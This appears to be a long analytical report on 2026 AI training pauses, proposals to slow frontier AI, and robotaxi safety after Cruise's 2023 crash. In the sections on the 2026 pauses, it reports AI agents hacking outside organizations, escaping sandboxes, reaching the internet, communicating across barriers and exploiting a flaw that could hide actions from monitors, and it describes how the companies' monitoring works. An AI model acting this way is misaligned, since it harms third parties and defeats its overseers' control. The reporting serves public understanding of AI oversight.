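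*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had made the case for this measure on 22 November. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve long-open mathematical problems. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the later model.

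Perplexity continues to fall after models have mastered the ordinary tests, and developers can track it during training. It also reflects improvements that a limit on computing power would miss, such as a better way to train a model on the same chips. But nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but conceded that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Perplexity also compares models only with one another, so by itself it can't show how far a machine exceeds human intelligence.

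### Why the scores are hard to compare

Laboratories use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If another laboratory's tokenizer cut the same text into six tokens instead of four, and the overall probability stayed at 1/64, the perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2, and its logarithm would fall from 1.04 to 0.69. That improvement is larger than the distance from GPT-3.5 to the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, even though the model is no better. Real differences between tokenizers are usually smaller, but a legal limit would have to allow for them.

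Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text, which would solve this part of the problem. A 24-byte text with a probability of 1/64 has six bits of uncertainty, or a quarter of a bit per byte, however the text is split into tokens. Suleyman also reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test sample, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison worked because OpenAI let Microsoft use the sample and both companies use the same tokenizer.

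The choice of test text also matters, because a model does better on material that resembles its training data. OpenAI's sample is private, so outsiders can't verify its scores. If OpenAI published the sample, developers could train on it and lower their scores without improving their models. An independent body could hold a secret sample and run the test itself, but laboratories would have to give it access to unreleased models.

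A larger weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Its models improved greatly over that time, mostly through later training and longer reasoning. A limit on perplexity set in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Perplexity is useful as an early warning but would make a poor limit on its own, and Altman and Brockman themselves propose using it alongside other evaluations.

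### A pause enforced through chips

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a pause that would not require measuring intelligence. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making "inference-only" chips. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question. Training also requires calculating how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and then changing them. An inference-only chip would be very inefficient at these extra operations. Some versions would have an approved model's numbers built permanently into the circuit.

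Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that governments could enforce a pause because so few companies make the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. A single computer training a small model might escape notice, but anyone training a model well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and would have to disguise the work. Existing training chips would go out of service as new inference chips replaced them.

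William Fithian and Wesley Holliday described a pause of about ten years. Its length would depend partly on how fast training becomes more efficient, since better methods would let someone violate the pause with fewer chips. During the pause, people could keep using approved models, and scientists could train other models for declared purposes at internationally supervised sites.

The English version of the article, published in Mint, acknowledges several difficulties. Inspectors would need a sufficiently complete count of existing chips and would have to watch chip factories closely. Companies with government-approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them. American and Chinese leaders might also lose patience.

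Counting the chips may be the hardest part, because companies have already installed enormous numbers of them and a hidden stock would be most valuable early in the pause. AI could also become more capable under the plan, since people could get more out of an approved model by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools. Of the proposals, this one is still the most concrete about verification, because inspectors can count machines far more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe.

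### Rivals and China

The usual objection to slowing down is that competitors won't. A company that waits alone falls behind, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, the day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models. In response to the objection, Amodei proposes writing the rules into law so that no American company can gain by ignoring them.

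American law doesn't bind Chinese companies, and President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei would pair his rules with a ban on sending chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. He believes the American lead, sometimes 6 to 12 months, leaves room for more care.

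Others reply that China's progress depends partly on America's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. The second estimate is much less certain because that situation has never existed.

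A slowdown's effect on the American lead over China depends on what American companies hold back. The ChinaTalk analysis suggests that delaying the release of new models would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink it. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would also shrink it, because the wait restricts what a company does with a model internally but still lets the company sell the model to customers, which exposes it to copying. The lead would probably survive one such wait, but repeated waits would erode it if China did not slow down too. Export controls are therefore an essential part of his plan, and opponents such as Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed with him on China all year.

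### Who would gain from the rules

Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape its rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, made this accusation in 2025, saying the company was using fear to get its way. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagreed, arguing that real regulatory influence builds over years and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and the public distrusts the industry, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

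Amodei's plan exempts smaller companies, which answers part of the charge. But a newcomer would still have to pay for testing and evaluators once it reached the frontier, just as it began to threaten the established companies. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% the day the essay came out, but this is poor evidence that investors expected rules to protect the company. The essay also described how quickly Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that passage drew attention as several software companies' shares fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026).

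Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, suspects Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. He called Amodei's essay very good but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft of October 2026. That draft would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the model threatened imminent catastrophe. In the essay, Amodei instead argued that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law. One of Anthropic's top lobbyists had already promised to revise the draft. To test Anthropic's position, Bullock sensibly proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

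### Antitrust law and delayed benefits

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to build better products could look like one. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's plan is more exposed to this objection because it relies on agreement among laboratories. They could probably share safety tests without much trouble, but agreeing to limit capability is riskier. Congress can solve this problem by imposing the limit itself or by exempting the agreement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would rather have laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, but then they would have to face the antitrust problem first.

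Delay would also make people wait for AI's benefits, which troubles Amodei more than most advocates of slowing down. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, the extra year or two he wants would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. He replies that careless development could lead to far more. The chip-based pause would avoid part of this loss, since doctors and researchers could keep using existing models for ten years and would lose only what better ones might have added. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that loss, or of how much the extra time would reduce the risk.

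### The politics of slowing down

Trump has played down wider worries about AI and warned that strict rules could slow American progress. In September he called the campaign to slow down a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. His administration has preferred voluntary promises, above all the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed that month. Amodei welcomed the accord but said that one company breaking its commitments could endanger the public.

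Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think Amodei asks for far too little. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The permanent ban would write into law the kind of relinquishment that Joy called for in 2000. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where the driver should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. Casar repeated the demand within hours of Amodei's November essay.

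On 1 December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, but reactions were more mixed than that. Bullock liked the content but doubted the company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed that companies should remain liable and that states should be free to go further, but worried that companies could satisfy the rules on risk reports and testing without becoming any safer. He also asked Amodei whether he would want a pause if every country took part. Amodei has opposed a pause partly because authoritarian states could get ahead, and a worldwide pause would remove that reason.

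According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. This should give bills of this kind a better hearing, though Trump could still veto them.

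## What AI companies paused in 2026 and what they did with the time

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of its work twice, and each decided for itself when to stop and restart. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outpaced safety research, because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors went ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

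OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It paused training again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

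On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed a summer pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether. Anthropic also halted external evaluations and gave no date for resuming them, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. In November, it postponed training its next model until January, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

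| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that the coming Astra model could be dangerously good at hacking | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Claude models took unauthorized actions on real systems during hacking tests | No incident; Anthropic wanted a higher safety standard before training |
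| What stopped | RL training of the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned RL run | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | The riskiest RL training, and external evaluations | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and service to customers | AI agents' test attacks on OpenAI's own defences | Other training; internal tests resumed after a brief stop | Smaller research projects and sales of existing models |
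| Length | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | 11 days | Several weeks | At least six weeks |
| Condition for restarting | Safety and security requirements that OpenAI set | Repairs and tests of the new defences | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before going back | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety |
| Who could check | OpenAI; two outside groups reviewed some of its systems | OpenAI; the same groups had not verified its repairs | Anthropic; it planned an outside review of the incidents | Anthropic; outside evaluators have partial access |
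| Main sources | OpenAI | The Straits Times, The Tribune | Axios, Gizmodo | Mathur, UA.News |

### OpenAI's repairs in August and September

OpenAI first responded in July by stopping its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could restart. In mid-August, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research was due to move first.

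OpenAI used the August pause to separate untrusted code from the rest of its network and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and otherwise must pause the run. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first detection. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

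This is all OpenAI's own account, but it is specific enough to compare with later events. OpenAI designed the August controls so that one compromised job could not reach the internet by itself. Just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model got through anyway because of a configuration error. OpenAI contained the incident, but its new controls either did not cover that route or were set up wrongly.

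During its second pause, in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from sandboxes (isolated spaces for running code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI had therefore restarted its largest run in August with serious security flaws, which it fixed during the second pause before resuming.

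One of those faults, in the widely used data-compression tool Brotli, has a public record. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. After OpenAI contacted them, they released updates and published a notice of the flaw. Outsiders can check that notice, unlike most of the work done in these pauses.

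Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI under control. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the report but did not announce the restart until 23 October.

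OpenAI also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though routes that take more effort may exist. The September pause made OpenAI's systems safer, but nobody outside the company confirmed that they were safe enough to restart.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic's pause followed two disclosures. On 30 July the company reported that Claude had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. Staff had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In both cases Anthropic had removed the model's safeguards against hacking,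 so the incidents are weaker evidence about the versions that customers use.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The training pause had probably already begun by then, and outsiders learned of it two weeks later.

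Axios also reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave pretraining researchers security work and stopped developing some new features. But Gizmodo reports that the staff moves began in early April, so most of that work can't count as a result of the summer pause.

A change to Anthropic's tests is a better example of what it learned. The company later admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added new ones, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted systems, so testers can see whether a model goes outside them to look for a solution. The new tests reduce the problem, but Anthropic conceded that the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

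Stopping the external evaluations prevented another accident of the same kind, but it also took away one of the ways outsiders learn what a model will do.

### The delay from November to January

In his essay of 30 November, which set out his five principles for a law, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. The company wanted the extra time to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve the model's alignment with what people want.

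Mathur gives the fullest account of the work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from RL, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make the weights harder to steal. Other staff were improving the next model's training data and practice tasks. Before adopting new training methods, they were also checking whether these would make models harder to monitor.

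Amodei wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, a number he thought typical of what AI tools now find across the industry. The total means little unless we know how serious the issues were. Moving staff away from RL and pretraining is better evidence of sacrifice, since those teams make the models more capable.

Anthropic continued some research. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller projects were continuing and would make up for part of the delay, but far from all of it. If those projects produce a better training method, the January run will benefit from it. The next model may arrive less than six weeks late, or six weeks late and somewhat better.

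Six weeks is still a long time at the present pace. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is almost half that lead. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so the equivalent could be 8 to 18 weeks.

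Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the waiting period it wants Congress to require. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes later models more capable. It may use the model immediately for safety and security work. This restricts Anthropic less than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

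The harshest criticism of the delay is that nobody outside Anthropic can see it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training begins. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October. This disclosure supports the company more than the article acknowledges, because Anthropic told investors about the delay five weeks before the essay, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk, and warned them that safety measures could cost it revenue. The newsletter's author also believes that Anthropic postponed something.

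It is harder to judge whether the time was well spent. Outside evaluators have begun working inside the company, but thezvi wrote in early December that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given them the full employee-like access the companies had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, but its published findings were about the speed of progress, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, but he has not published a test for judging whether he should be satisfied.

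### What the laboratories released in the same months

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its large RL run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far. The August pause had interrupted some of Astra's training, but the longest delay was to a run for later versions.

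Astra was also much better than OpenAI's previous model at hacking, the ability that had alarmed the company in August. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Safeguards on the released version may limit how customers can use this ability. The pause gave OpenAI time to build those safeguards but did little to slow the improvement in hacking ability.

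Rivals kept releasing models throughout. When Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher on a general index of model intelligence, and Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 also beat it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. These events give some support to OpenAI's later claim that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", though it gave no figure. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, the month its next pretraining run was due to start.

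These releases show that the pauses hardly slowed what customers received in 2026. The pauses could still have had an effect, because a model released in September had mostly finished training before then. Anthropic's delay comes at the pretraining stage, so it would affect products in 2027. By then it will be hard to tell what the delay changed, since nobody outside the company knows how quickly the work would otherwise have gone.

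The longest pauses of the year delayed the release of finished models. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June because of its hacking ability, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably used up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that the US government also blocked releases by Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and that the companies complied until it reversed the orders. A company can keep using a model internally while it holds back the release, so these delays protected the public from misuse but did less to slow research.

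### Caution and commercial interest

People who think the pauses were prudent can point to incidents that affected outsiders. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It would have been reckless to keep training more capable agents in environments from which the existing ones had escaped. Both companies also gave up engineers' time and computing power, and OpenAI gave up a release, which is more than they needed to do just to look careful.

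But both companies also had commercial reasons to look careful. They were preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer, and a series of break-ins is bad publicity for a company that wants businesses to let its agents work on their systems. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the industry with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The comparison supports outside inspections, but it isn't evidence that either AI company hid anything about its pauses.

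Anthropic's listing has drawn the most suspicion. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings about AI keep appearing close to product launches or financing. That is true, but Anthropic launched products or raised money so often in 2026 that a warning on almost any date would have been close to one of these events.

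The share price doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then fallen to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the day of the essay, the shares were up about 7% in the morning, according to Tech Trenches, and closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track them to buy. The six-week delay clearly didn't frighten investors, but it's impossible to tell how many of them liked it.

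Some of the work serves both safety and profit. A restricted computing cluster makes it harder for a hostile government to steal a dangerous model. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from competitors, so the company would have good reason to build one even if it cared only about profit. Alignment work is less obviously self-serving, because a model can sell well with faults that customers rarely encounter. Anthropic has not reported how it divided the extra staff between security and alignment.

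## Robotaxis after the San Francisco crash of October 2023

The AI companies that paused work in 2026 decided for themselves when to resume. By contrast, robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel, need permits in California, and the state can withdraw them immediately. On 24 October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept its permits and expanded.

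Robotaxis are closer to machine maturity than the humanoids now in factories, because they drive themselves all day on open streets. They still depend on remote staff, who answer questions when the software can't resolve a situation.

### The crash

Shortly before 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. The light turned green, and a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the intersection against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), and its driver fled.

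Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's response, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University used both reports to reconstruct what the car did. While the pedestrian was in its lane, the car more than doubled its speed because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software also predicted paths on which she and the Nissan could collide, but it did not treat this as a danger.

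The Nissan threw her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. If the Cruise car had braked at that moment, it would have missed her. It sent its first braking command about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph, and ran over her with a front wheel.

The software then classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to follow by pulling over and clearing the road. Engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her legs throughout. The car stopped early only because her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

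Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, and San Francisco had complained for months about robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. Koopman suggests this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to let its cars move again so quickly. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Requiring the car to wait for them after hitting anything would probably have prevented the dragging.

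### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning a Cruise manager told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian under it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed regulators that day, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state. Executives were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact, and they planned to let a 45-second video "speak for itself".

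Officials from the city's police, fire and transport agencies saw the whole video, noticed the second movement and asked about it. A poor internet connection probably kept the video from playing properly for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Nobody from Cruise told either agency about the dragging. A Cruise employee said he had offered the video to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, but the official he spoke to remembered no such offer. Reporters saw only a shortened version without the dragging.

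Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse, because a bad connection can't explain them. NHTSA requires a description of what happens before, during and after a crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, but its written report that day left out the dragging, and so did a second report on 11 October. Cruise didn't describe the dragging in a written report to NHTSA until early November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024.

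Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and GM, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not show that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But the firm did not interview the regulators, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, but this admission is still stronger evidence than a finding by Cruise's own lawyers.

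### The suspension and the end of Cruise

The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permits mainly because the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and still allowed tests with a safety driver in the car. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes and account for the incomplete information it had given, all to the DMV's satisfaction.

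Before the suspension, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt. The Public Utilities Commission had just allowed robotaxi companies to expand without limit, over the city's objections. After the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated a demand that the commission reverse that decision.

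Three days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars in every city. On 2 November it recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept the car still after the crash. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, including the chief executive, and Cruise then cut 24% of its workforce.

The penalties were small compared with Cruise's losses. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required regular reports for at least two years on where the cars drove, how the software changed and which traffic laws the cars broke. The criminal fine was $500,000, and prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement within three years. GM reported that Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024, while the fleet was out of service (The Verge Today, 2024). The two penalties together equal about ten hours of losses at that rate, though Cruise had also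 lost money before the suspension.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would take. Cruise never resumed its driverless service. The suspension contributed to GM's decision but did not require it, since GM could have kept working towards new permits.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo expanded city by city. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* in eWeek. By June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, including 92 million in Phoenix and 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area.

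Waymo researchers wrote the main safety study, which covers 56.7 million of these miles, and the journal Traffic Injury Prevention accepted it after peer review. They compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers over the same distance, counting crashes regardless of fault. According to Waymo, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% rarer, those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% rarer, intersection crashes with injuries were 96% rarer, and crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% rarer.

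An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, supports the direction of these results. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, although its rate in Austin was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's larger figures are for crashes with injuries, so the 68% doesn't contradict them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Waymo's researchers had found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes over its first 7.1 million miles.

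Many human drivers use old cars, so a comparison with them could make any new vehicle look safe. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles therefore also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver aids. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

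Waymo's newest figures run to June 2026 and give both the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided. Dividing the number avoided by the percentage reduction gives the number of crashes human drivers would have had, and subtracting the number avoided from that gives the number Waymo had. The intervals below are calculated from these counts. They account for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is wider.

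| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. A biased benchmark is a more serious worry, since human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported and researchers have to estimate the missing ones. The cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the results are weak evidence about other roads. The crash counts rely on the same federal reporting system to which Cruise gave a false report. That report omitted information but did disclose the crash, so a count like this one would still have included it.

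Collision statistics leave out some harm, such as delays to emergency vehicles. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes far more driving than comparing injury rates. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a company paper, gives the general rule that detecting a difference takes more miles when the events are rare and fewer when the difference is large.

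American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet would average three deaths in 250 million miles, with a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of having none. A fleet with no deaths therefore needs to drive about 250 million miles before anyone can claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it is safer than average.

Waymo has just passed that distance, but the method behind that figure counts crashes regardless of fault, and people have died in crashes that other drivers caused. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Counting one death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and counting two raises it to about 525 million.

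If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below average, like its injury rate, 525 million miles would give it a good chance of showing that it is safer than average. The company adds about 50 million miles a quarter and would reach that distance in late 2027. A fleet that was only 20% safer would need about 12 billion miles. Both distances are probably too low, because the national average includes rural roads, which have more deaths per mile than city roads.

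### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that engineers had designed the software to keep cars out of the way of buses, so a car would stop correctly, then calculate that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on.

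Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The district asked Waymo more than once to stop driving while pupils were using the buses. The request was reasonable, since it would have applied for a few hours a day in one city until somebody had shown that the repair worked, but the district had no power to enforce it.

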